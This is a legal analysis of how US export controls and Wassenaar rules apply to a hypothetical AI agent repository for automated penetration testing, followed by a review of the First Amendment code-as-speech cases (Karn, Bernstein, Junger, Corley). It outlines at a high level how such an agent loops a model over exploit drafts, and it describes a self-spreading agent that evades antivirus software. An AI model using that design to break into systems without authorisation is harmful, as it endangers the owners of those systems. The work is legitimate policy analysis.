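The intrusion-software entries do not require a licence to send a finished exploit abroad, but may require one to send an explanation of how to build it. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* confirm that exploits are outside the entries even if their owner keeps them secret. BIS also says it would not ask a company to share the technical details of a zero-day flaw. Military exploits may still fall under the State Department's rules.

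4E001.a and 4E001.c exclude technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, whoever receives it. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for getting it fixed, in order to fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS's examples of such people include system administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and organisers of bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws.

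Researchers who exchange exploit techniques out of general interest do not qualify for the vulnerability disclosure exclusion, because the recipient has no flaw to fix. But BIS says much of what they exchange is not controlled, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics and lists of products thought to have flaws.

The exclusions cover only technology, so a company that sends a foreign incident team a 4D004 program has to rely on a licence exception. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) differs by defining incident response as exchanging software as well as information.

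### Licence Exception ACE

BIS created Licence Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) so that the new entries would not obstruct ordinary security work. It permits exports to most destinations, but DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes it as highly fact-specific and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. The text in force in August 2026, given in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, restricts the exception's use by country, customer and expected use.

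BIS sorts countries into groups for the country restrictions. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries such as Iran, and ACE is unavailable for them. Group D contains countries of concern, divided into D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo. China is in both D:1 and D:5. France is not in Group D.

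Government customers from any Group D country are ineligible, even for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. BIS makes narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are also in a more trusted group, A:6. For example, their national incident response teams can receive controlled tools to deal with an attack.

A private customer in a D:1 or D:5 country is also ineligible, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or the customer is a subsidiary of an American company, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, or a civil medical institution. BIS excludes these classes of customer from its definition of a government customer, so even a state-owned Chinese bank appears to qualify.

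"Government end user" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as utilities and transport operators in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. One commenter warned that exporters would have to check a researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw. BIS accepted that they sometimes would, but kept the rule so that Group D governments could not obtain the tools through intermediaries.

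ACE is less restrictive for deemed exports. If the American company showed the source code of its exploit module to a Chinese engineer in its Boston office, ACE would permit the disclosure unless the engineer was acting for the Chinese government. Sending the same code to that engineer in Shanghai would usually require a licence.

The last restriction, which applies in every country, bars an exporter from using ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of information or information systems" without authorisation from the owner, operator or administrator. Under BIS's definition, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

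Exporters do not have to verify every target that a customer will attack, but they cannot ignore warning signs. One such sign is a customer who asks the exporter to remove the step that checks whether a target is in scope and won't say why. Several commenters wanted clearer guidance on "reason to know", but BIS replied that its general advice on knowing one's customer was sufficient.

### Classifying the test repository

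BIS says in its FAQ that the entries cover a penetration-testing tool if its developer built or adapted it specifically to launch intrusion software, such as exploits. The entries do not cover port scanners, packet sniffers, protocol analysers, or vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them and extracting data.

| Part | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control loop | Outside the entries if sent alone | It can run any kind of task |
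| 2. English instructions | Mostly outside; detailed exploit-writing guidance may be 4E001.c | Describing tactics is not enough |
| 3. Scanner wrappers | Outside | Scanners do not exploit flaws |
| 4. Exploit module | Stored exploits outside; the part that writes them probably 4D004 | It generates intrusion software |
| 5. Delivery and control module | 4D004 without encryption; usually 5D002 with it | Encryption entries take priority |
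| 6. Download script | Outside | It only fetches a file |

If the company sends all six parts as one product, the whole product probably falls under 4D004, or under 5D002 if the encryption works. The company could avoid this by sending parts 1, 3 and 6 separately, though they would be much less useful.

Part 2 raises a question that older hacking tools did not, which is whether prose instructions to a model count as software. BIS defines a program as a series of instructions for carrying out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Instructions telling a model to "scan the host, then try the most promising flaw" carry out a process once the model turns them into commands. If that counts as conversion, the prose is software and 4D004 could apply to it. If not, it is at most technology. Technology is the more natural reading, because a person can read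 and follow the instructions without a computer.

For part 4, the answer depends on whether the exploits meet the definition of intrusion software. The regulation covers software that defeats protective countermeasures as well as software that evades monitoring tools. One sentence in the FAQ seems more lenient, since it treats a penetration-testing tool as uncontrolled if its developer did not design it to evade monitoring tools. A company whose module writes exploits that are easy to detect but break through memory protections would be unwise to rely on that sentence.

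### Whether an agent is "specially designed"

4D004 applies only to software specially designed or modified for the listed purposes. BIS defines "specially designed" in two steps. The first step covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the functions in the entry, and it can also cover software for use with a listed commodity. The second step releases some of these items.

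BIS illustrates the test with a garage door opener. One entry controls devices that set off explosive charges electrically. An opener also sends a signal, and someone could connect it to a charge, but its developers gave it only a limited range and fairly simple encoding, so nothing about it is special to detonation. A general coding assistant such as Claude Code is similar. A user can ask it to break into a server, but nothing in its design is peculiar to delivering intrusion software. The test repository's control loop, on its own, is also like the opener.

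The exploit module is harder to classify because a general-purpose model writes the exploits. The company could argue that the module is only a convenient way to ask the model for something it can already do. But BIS looks for a "direct and proximate causal relationship" between an item's properties and the controlled function. BIS would have the better argument if the module runs each draft against a test machine, returns the errors to the model and repeats until an exploit works, because the module then contributes a good deal to the result. Its case would be weaker if the module only passes a request to the model and saves the answer.

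Software that meets the first test can still qualify for release, for example if it has the same function, performance and form as software used in an uncontrolled product already in production. For software, "form" means design, logic flow and algorithms. A control loop copied unchanged from an ordinary coding assistant should therefore qualify, but a new loop written for hacking might not.

Another route is for software developed for general purposes, without knowledge of a particular product or type of product it would serve. Documents from the time of development must prove this. BIS suggests design documents, marketing plans and contracts, and an open-source project usually has similar evidence in its dated code changes and public discussions. These records would help a general framework that security testers adopted later, but would hurt the test repository if its first description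 advertised automated hacking.

The release rules apply to the term "specially designed", but 4D004 separately covers software modified for the listed purposes. BIS's 2015 version of 4D004 lacked the words "or modified", which the 2021 version added. A company that rebuilds a general-purpose agent to deliver exploits therefore probably cannot rely on the agent's original purpose.

### Programs that are themselves intrusion software

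A program can both break into a machine and launch further attacks from it. BIS says in its FAQ that software meeting the definition of intrusion software still counts as intrusion software even if it also generates, commands or delivers other intrusion software. 4D004 therefore does not cover it.

For agent frameworks, this could have the odd result that a more autonomous and stealthy design faces the lighter rule. Under the FAQ, an agent that installs itself on a victim's computer, hides from antivirus software, copies files and writes new exploits for other machines on the network would be uncontrolled intrusion software. A simpler console that stays on the operator's own computer and launches the same exploits would fall under 4D004.

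The scope of this answer is uncertain. BIS gives it while discussing "payload", meaning code that an attacker has delivered onto a targeted device, so one could limit it to programs that run on that device. A broader reading would apply it to any framework designed to get past a firewall and extract data, which would leave little for 4D004 to control. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement in the same FAQ that the entries cover tools specially designed to launch exploits, so the narrower reading is better. Most of the test repository runs on the operator's machine, so the company could not safely rely on this answer for the whole repository, but it could for the program that part 5 installs on a target.

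The rule appears in guidance, not in the text of 4D004, so BIS could withdraw it without a new Wassenaar agreement. Even while it stands, technology for developing the self-spreading agent could fall under 4E001.c, which covers the development of intrusion software.

### Encrypted tools

Most serious attack tools encrypt their traffic, as part 5 of the test repository does. When a finished program fits both 4D004 and the main encryption entries, the encryption entries take priority if the encryption is present and usable. In 2015, BIS had proposed that the cybersecurity entries take priority, with the encryption procedures also applying.

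Many commercial penetration-testing products are 5D002 items. BIS classifies products under 5D002 if they encrypt files or data with a standard cipher, or if they crack passwords. If the developer removes or securely disables the encryption, 4D004 can then apply.

The encryption entries cover source code that performs the encryption, but the other parts of the source code can fall under the cybersecurity entries when a company exports them separately. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* gives the similar example of intrusion code that a developer has not yet combined with encryption code. A company might therefore export the compiled version of part 5 as a 5D002 item but need a different classification for its delivery code.

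The change of category also means that encrypted tools use Licence Exception ENC instead of ACE. ENC has its own conditions on customers and, for penetration tools, depends on a BIS classification. Under the 2021 rule, ENC had no equivalent to ACE's bar on known unauthorised use, so a vendor could have avoided the bar by adding encryption to a hacking tool. BIS's final rule in the Federal Register added an equivalent restriction to ENC for code-breaking items, network penetration tools, and automated tools that analyse and respond to network vulnerabilities. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes this as closing a potential loophole. A public copy of the same encrypted source code would usually be outside the EAR under § 742.15(b).

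### One private copy, three recipients

Suppose the American company has a private, unencrypted version of the exploit module, and that 4D004 describes it. Three customers want a copy.

The company can export the tool to a bank in France under License Exception ACE. France is not in Country Group D or E, so the rules for government and private customers don't block the export. The company needs no licence unless it knows or has reason to know that the bank, or someone who will get the tool from the bank, plans to attack systems without authorisation. It should still check the bank against the government's lists of restricted parties.

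An exporter normally needs a licence to send a controlled tool to a software company in Shanghai, because the company is a private customer in a D:1 country. BIS does not accept the customer's general wish for better security as a reason to waive the licence, because that wish does not make the customer responsible for fixing a particular flaw or make the export part of fixing it. The exporter normally needs no licence if the customer is a bank, an insurer, a hospital or the subsidiary of an American company, or if the tool is going to the customer's incident team to resolve an actual attack. The exporter could also run the security test itself from a server in the United States, which BIS does not treat as an export.

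A Chinese ministry cannot receive the module under ACE for any purpose, because it is a government customer from a Group D country and China is not in the A:6 group that qualifies for the narrow exceptions. The company would have to apply for a licence even if the ministry were responding to an attack on its own network.

The company could still tell the ministry about a flaw in the ministry's systems and explain how an attacker would exploit it, so long as the explanation was meant to get the flaw fixed. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure takes that technology out of 4E001 even for a government customer. Subject to the separate rules on prohibited users and uses, the company could also send the exploit itself, which is not on the list, but not the program that writes exploits.

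If the module used encryption, the seller would have to check each customer's eligibility again under ENC. The ministry would remain ineligible if it were a defence, intelligence or similarly sensitive body. The Shanghai company might well become eligible once BIS had classified the product, because ENC's conditions for penetration tools depend mainly on whether the customer is part of a government. Adding encryption could therefore make a hacking tool easier to sell to a private customer in China, as long as the seller had no reason to expect misuse.

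### The General Software Note and consensus

The Wassenaar list has its own exemption for public code, which applies in every member state that follows the list. Its General Software Note releases software that is "in the public domain", which in Wassenaar's terms means available without restrictions on further dissemination. As in the American definition of "published", copyright does not count as a restriction. The Note therefore releases the public test repository whatever its exploit module can do. The Wassenaar Arrangement's outreach presentation *Changes Made to the Lists 2012-2016* gives penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item and open-source penetration-testing software as an example of an uncontrolled one.

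The Note also releases software sold from stock at retail to anyone, if customers can install it without much help from the supplier. This provision matters for commercial versions of agent frameworks, but it does not release encryption items. The United States applies it through a licence exception called TSU. In 2015 BIS proposed excluding cybersecurity software from TSU, but the 2021 rule did not include that exclusion. A company that sells a hacking tool off the shelf can therefore argue that TSU applies. However, the BIS FAQ does not list TSU among the ways to avoid a licence, so a cautious company would ask BIS first.

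Changing the Note would be difficult. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an amendment. The states did fix a flawed entry in 2017, but that took two rounds of talks and made the controls narrower. An amendment to control public agent code would make them wider, and its supporters would have to persuade governments whose own developers and security companies use that code.

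A member can also add controls on its own, as the United States did with gun files, but the Note would still exempt the same kind of code in other member countries.

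## Source code as speech in the encryption cases

A licence requirement for posting agent code would also have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. In the 1990s, when posting encryption source code online without a licence could lead to prison, three Americans challenged the rules on encryption software on First Amendment grounds. The courts reached different conclusions, and the government loosened the rules before the Supreme Court heard any of the cases.

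Officials worried about encryption because American agencies intercept foreign communications and can't read messages that are well encrypted. Until late 1996 the State Department controlled encryption software as a military item under the ITAR. President Clinton then moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's control under the EAR, while the first lawsuits were under way.

### Karn: a book and a disk

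In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the book was not covered. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code. The department classified the diskette as a "defense article", a category that also includes tanks and military radar. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

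In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He dismissed the claim that the department had misclassified the disk, because the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing such decisions. The act could not bar constitutional claims, so he then considered Karn's free speech argument.

Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code together with its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. He did not rule on code without comments, but remarked that source codes are "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

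Richey then asked why the government was regulating the disk. American courts presume that a restriction on speech is invalid if the government imposed it because it dislikes the ideas expressed. If the government had another reason, courts apply a test that is easier for the government to pass, from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government must be acting within its powers, and the rule must further an important interest and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Richey applied this test because he found that the State Department wanted to keep foreign messages readable and did not care what ideas Karn expressed.

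Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, since people abroad could already get the algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not review. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. Anyone could type or scan the printed code into a computer, but Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk.

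Karn appealed, but the transfer to Commerce took place before the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding the constitutional questions. Richey's opinion is the most favourable of the three to a government that wants to control code, but it is one trial judge's reasoning, and no appeal court has endorsed or rejected it.

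### Bernstein: the Snuffle program

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method he called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns a piece of data into a short, distinctive output from which nobody can recover the original. American rules controlled the export of encryption programs but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle demonstrated the problem by turning an ordinary hash function into an encryption system.

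He described the method in an academic paper, in two short programs in the language C, and in English instructions that restated the programs almost line by line. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his paper, code and instructions for Snuffle. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one for all three. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence.

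In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first judge to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (N.D. Cal. 1996), she held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing).

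By then the government had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose new rules kept the licence requirement. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the poster blocked foreign access, and the exclusion for other published software did not apply. Printed encryption code remained exempt. In August 1997 Judge Patel struck down these rules too, partly because they singled out encryption software. She wrote that the exception for print "makes little or no sense and is untenable", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. Judge Richey had found the same distinction rational a year earlier.

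The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

### The majority's argument

Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion. She explained that licensing schemes for speech carry two particular dangers. People who need an official's approval may censor themselves to get it, and officials can abuse their power without anyone noticing. The Supreme Court therefore lets people challenge some schemes "on their face", which means attacking the whole scheme without first applying for a licence. Her argument, in outline, was:

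1. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another.
2. The regulations require a licence before anyone publishes encryption source code electronically.
3. Officials may refuse the licence whenever they think the export is inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".
4. The regulations set no firm deadline for a final decision, and they bar judicial review.
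5. A licensing scheme with these features, applied directly to expression, is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

Bernstein supported the first premise with sworn statements from programmers and cryptographers, which the government did not rebut. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, gave the example of square roots. Knowing the definition of a square root is not enough to find one. An ancient method is to guess, average the guess with the number divided by the guess, and repeat until the answer is close enough. A few lines of code can state this method precisely, and other people can run the code to test it. Fletcher compared source code to the equations that mathematicians publish. She added that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify requiring a license for economics papers that contain them.

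The government accepted that cryptographers communicate through source code, but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it, and that programmers write in languages like C partly so that other people can read their work. More importantly, she reasoned that a little "direct functionality" does not remove the protection given to speech. Otherwise, the government could require licenses for spoken words once computers could respond to them.

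The government also argued that its rules were "laws of general application", which do not single out expression and so escape this kind of challenge. The Supreme Court's example of such a law was a building-permit requirement, which applies to a newspaper building a printing plant as it does to anyone else. Fletcher answered that a building department seldom gets a chance to punish a newspaper, whereas export officials reviewed cryptographers' work regularly. Software vendors had already told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the officials who controlled their licences. Fletcher held that the government's purpose did not matter at this stage, and the dissenting judge agreed.

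For the fourth premise, Fletcher used three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor may hold up speech only for a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court to suppress the speech and prove its case there. Under the EAR, officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Appeals within the department had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The rules therefore failed the first two requirements, so Fletcher did not decide whether the censor also had to go to court. Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether every licensing scheme needs that safeguard.

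She called the holding narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive or decide whether the encryption rules were content-neutral. She also noted that the government may be able to stop a publication that would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

### The dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson agreed that Bernstein used code to express ideas, and thought Bernstein might win a challenge limited to his own work. But Nelson did not think this entitled Bernstein to have the whole scheme struck down.

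Nelson argued mainly that most people who obtain encryption source code want to protect their messages, and that few of them could explain what a single line does. Turning the code into a working program takes a few keystrokes. He therefore saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and exporting it as conduct that people do not commonly associate with expression, unlike picketing or handing out leaflets. The regulations also covered encryption hardware but not printed articles, which suggested to him that the government was regulating what encryption does. He would have sent the case back for the trial court to consider how the regulations applied to Bernstein himself.

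Fletcher replied that the only evidence in the record on how often people use source code expressively came from Bernstein, and it indicated that they often do. That was a fair answer on this record, but a better-prepared government could have disputed it. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher's opinion but recognised the validity of Nelson's view that code also controls computers. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

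### Junger: protected although it works

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In July 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs fell under the encryption entry, 5D002. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained 5D002 software. A federal trial judge ruled against him, holding that encryption source code is "inherently functional". Nelson relied on that ruling in his dissent.

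Junger won his appeal in *Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The Supreme Court had already said that the Constitution protects Arnold Schoenberg's music and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, so speech need not be easy to understand. Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about ...".

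In Martin's view, a program's function does not remove its First Amendment protection, but it does affect how far the government may regulate it. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which includes the *O'Brien* requirement of an important government interest. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will reduce them directly and materially. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but could not tell from the record whether it did so here. Because Commerce had just amended the rules, he sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them on their face.

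*Karn* and *Junger* differ most over how much evidence the government must provide. In *Karn*, Judge Richey applied the *O'Brien* test, whereas in *Junger*, Judge Martin described a similar test but left any use of it to the trial court. Richey accepted the President's judgment that exports of encryption software would harm the country, even if the same software was available abroad. Martin would have required the government to prove that its rule helped. A government with good evidence could win under either approach, but one with only a general fear of harm would probably win only under Richey's.

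### What the decisions are worth now

After losing in Bernstein, the government asked the court to hear the case again, announcing the request in the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On 30 September, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion.

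Because the opinion was withdrawn, it is not binding precedent, even in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, where GitHub has its headquarters. Lawyers can still use Fletcher's reasoning, but a judge is free to reject it. Popular accounts often leave out the withdrawal. For example, the digital rights group EFF, whose lawyers helped Bernstein, reports the 1999 victory but not the withdrawal in the summary on its case page, *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*.

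The larger panel never heard the case, because the government changed the rules first. On 14 January 2000, BIS, then named the Bureau of Export Administration, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The new rules let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence or a review, as long as they sent the bureau the code or its internet address by the time of export. One notice was enough, and the bureau estimated that it would take five minutes. Open-source developers did not have to screen downloads, and posting code where anyone could get it did not count as "knowledge" that it would reach a prohibited country.

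The code remained subject to the EAR, and knowingly exporting it to seven countries, including Iran and Cuba, was still banned. But people no longer had to ask permission before publishing, the requirement the 1999 majority had found most objectionable. The present rule is looser still and requires a notice only for unusual cryptography.

In March 2000, according to EFF's index of case papers, Bernstein asked the appeal court to send the case back so that the trial court could examine the new rules. The appeal court did so in April. His lawyers objected that researchers still had to report their code to the government if they published it online but not if they published it on paper. In January 2002 his *Second Supplemental Complaint* again alleged prior restraint, along with vagueness and overbreadth.

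Bernstein never got a ruling on these claims. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said at an October 2002 hearing that the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers engaged in legitimate research. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 and said that Bernstein could return if the government seriously threatened to enforce the rules. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse gives the reason as lack of standing, meaning that he had no sufficient injury to sue over. It dates the dismissal to July, while McCullagh dates it to October.

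Junger is the only one of the three appeal decisions that still stands and decides whether code is speech. It binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, but does not establish that requiring a licence to export source code is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court did not rule on that question in any of the three cases.

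The government twice changed its rules while an appeal was pending, and each time the court sent the case back without a constitutional ruling. Bernstein's lawyers complained that officials were doing this to derail his case. Programmers still won a large practical victory, and McCullagh reported that observers credited the lawsuits with forcing it. But the victory came through regulation, so a later administration could reverse it the same way and argue the constitutional question again.

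### A licence for publishing agent code

Suppose BIS amended § 734.7 so that any agent framework with an exploit module stayed subject to the EAR after its author posted it. Suppose it also counted the posting as an export and reviewed each licence application for consistency with national security and foreign policy interests. The maintainer of the test repository then sues without applying for a licence.

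The maintainer's strongest argument would be about the licensing procedure. The standard for refusing a licence would be as vague as the one in 1999, and the scheme would again lack a time limit if the President could hold an application indefinitely. A court that followed Fletcher would strike the rule down without deciding how dangerous agent frameworks are.

But it would first have to find that the rule was closely enough connected to expression, and the answer may vary across the repository. Security researchers publish exploits partly to prove that a flaw is real and to show others how it works, so the exploit module (part 4) resembles the code in Bernstein. The control loop (part 1) expresses a method for dividing work between a model and its tools. The scanner wrappers (part 3) and the download script (part 6) express much less. The maintainer would need sworn statements from researchers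 about how they use such code, as Bernstein had from cryptographers.

Fletcher placed Bernstein's English instructions even closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. Those instructions told a human programmer what to write, whereas the English instructions in part 2 tell a model what to do, and the model does it. A model following part 2 is in effect her example of a computer that obeys spoken commands. She thought that such computers should not give the government new power over speech, and her reasoning favours the maintainer. But the example was a hypothetical in an opinion that the court later withdrew, and she was not thinking of commands that could break into a hospital's network.

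The government also has a stronger argument against the test repository than it had against Snuffle, because Snuffle was an incomplete demonstration and the repository is a finished product that many people will run without reading. Nelson's description of ordinary users fits the repository well, and the government could look for evidence it did not have in 1999, such as the project's documentation. Government lawyers in Karn's case noted that he had offered his disk to people who wanted to add encryption to their applications. A project page that promised "automated hacking in one command" would be stronger evidence against the maintainer.

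On another point, the government's position would be weaker than in Bernstein. Nelson could describe the encryption rules as general controls on a type of product, hardware or software. Private copies of the exploit module probably already need a licence or an exception under 4D004, so the new rule would add only a control on publishing. The government would find it hard to argue that such a rule affects publication only incidentally.

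A court that followed Junger would require the government to prove that the harm is real and that the rule materially reduces it. The government could show real harm, since hackers have already used ARTEX against organisations around the world. It would have more trouble showing a material reduction, because developers abroad could keep publishing similar tools and existing copies would remain online. Karn made much the same argument about encryption, but Richey refused to consider it. The maintainer's prospects would therefore depend largely on which court heard the case.

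The national security exception would probably not save the rule. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan would have limited it to harms comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. An agent framework causes harm only after other people choose targets and attack them, perhaps months later. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw in a power grid's control systems would come closer, but the government could ask a court to stop that publication without requiring everyone else to get a license.

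### Safeguards that would cure the defects

A government that wanted a lawful licensing scheme could start from the failures that Fletcher identified.

| Feature of the 1999 rules | What a new rule would need |
|---|---|
| Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy | Specific criteria, such as a listed capability and evidence that publication would give attackers something new |
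| The President had no deadline, and internal appeals had only to finish "within a reasonable time" | One short deadline that covers every stage, after which the author may publish |
| No court could review a refusal | Quick review by a court that can examine the reasons |
| The author, not the government, had to start any lawsuit | A duty on BIS to go to court and prove its case |

The last row goes further than the majority, because Fletcher left open whether it was required. A careful drafter would include it anyway, because a volunteer with no income from a project is unlikely to sue. The criteria and judicial review also depend on each other. Fletcher observed that review would mean little if officials had unlimited discretion, since a judge would have no standard for evaluating a refusal.

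BIS could write better criteria and deadlines itself, but Congress would probably have to provide for judicial review. The export statute of the 1990s excluded Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, and ECRA contains a similar exclusion. Authors could still bring constitutional claims, as Karn did, but these are slower and narrower than an appeal against a refusal.

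Even a short deadline for licensing decisions could be disruptive. An active repository may change several times a day, and a developer could not work normally if each change to the exploit module took two weeks to approve. BIS could license a project once and allow later changes, but a harmless project could then become dangerous without further review.

These safeguards would cure only the procedural defects. The rule would still have to pass a test of its substance, and none of the three cases settled which test applies to agent code. The procedural objection applies only to licensing. Fletcher, quoting the Supreme Court, noted that even where the government may ban a manner of speech outright, it may not make that speech depend on an official's "boundless discretion". A law that punished people for knowingly supplying exploit code to criminals would raise other First Amendment questions,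 but it would not be a prior restraint of this kind. A duty to notify BIS is milder than a licence, but Bernstein's lawyers considered it unconstitutional, and no court decided whether they were right.

### Compiled code

The cases concern source code and leave the status of compiled programs, or object code, largely open. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers use it to communicate. Martin's holding is also limited to source code, and his main reason, that programmers can read it, is much weaker for a string of binary digits. Some specialists can read object code, but few people would choose it to explain an idea.

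Patel's order covered compiled encryption programs, and the Ninth Circuit let that part stand. The regulations defined software as a single category, and the majority did not think it had the power to rewrite them, as the government noted in its request for a rehearing. So even the withdrawn opinion protected compiled programs only because of how officials had drafted the rules. In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some public encryption binaries from export controls by regulation, without any court having ruled on them.

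The maintainer would therefore have a stronger constitutional claim for posting source code than for posting only a binary of the delivery module (part 5). But the line between source code and binary is less clear for agent frameworks than it was for Snuffle, because programmers often write these frameworks in languages like Python, whose source files a user can run without compiling them first. Fletcher's reply that source code cannot directly control a computer is less convincing when the readable file is also the one the user runs. Her other reply, that code does not lose protection because it has some function, does not depend on whether the code must be compiled.

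## Code that is also a working tool

The speech argument depends on the premise that the government is restricting what programmers tell one another. Officials can reply that they are restricting what a program does, and would restrict a machine that did the same thing. Judge Nelson made this reply in his *Bernstein* dissent. Two years later a different appeals court accepted a version of it, and it remains the government's best answer to the encryption cases.

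### The DVD decryption case

A restriction on speech is content-neutral if the government can justify it without referring to the ideas people express, as with a limit on loudspeakers at night. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, as in *Junger*. Under this test, the government does not have to choose the mildest rule available, as long as its rule does not burden much more speech than necessary.

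Film studios sell DVDs in encrypted form. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew online wrote DeCSS, a small program that removes the encryption. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted its source code and object code on the magazine's website with an article about it. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans offering technology designed mainly to break copy protection. The trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and to stop linking to other sites that carried it.

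The Second Circuit rejected Corley's appeal in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Judge Jon Newman agreed with him that code is speech when it conveys information to people who can read it, and he extended this to object code, which the encryption cases had left open. But the statute applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc. Newman held that this capability was not speech, so the ban was content-neutral. He contrasted code with a blueprint or a recipe, which achieves nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas a user of DeCSS only has to click.

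In considering whether the order restricted more speech than necessary, Newman stressed that anyone could send the program around the world in an instant. Corley had not shown that a milder rule would protect the studios equally well, so the court upheld the order.

A government lawyer could apply most of this reasoning to part 4 of the test repository, the exploit module. The harm from break-ins is at least as serious as the harm from copied films, and a user can run the module without understanding it. The analogy has two gaps, though. First, DeCSS did one thing, whereas an agent framework that writes exploits for an attacker also writes them for the hospital's own security team. Second, Congress had banned the technology outright, and the studios had to prove their case to a judge. An export rule would make authors ask officials for permission before publishing, and *Corley* does not resolve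 the prior-restraint objection to that.

The maintainer could also dispute that the rule is neutral. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, but it applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because whether the speakers broke the law depended on what they said. A rule triggered by a file's explanation of how to defeat memory protections looks similar. The government would answer that the rule is triggered by what happens when the file runs. That answer is stronger for the exploit module than for the English instructions in part 2.

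Security researchers have reason to distrust rules about what code does, since those rules apply to them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reports that Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Prosecutors charged Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, under the same statute.

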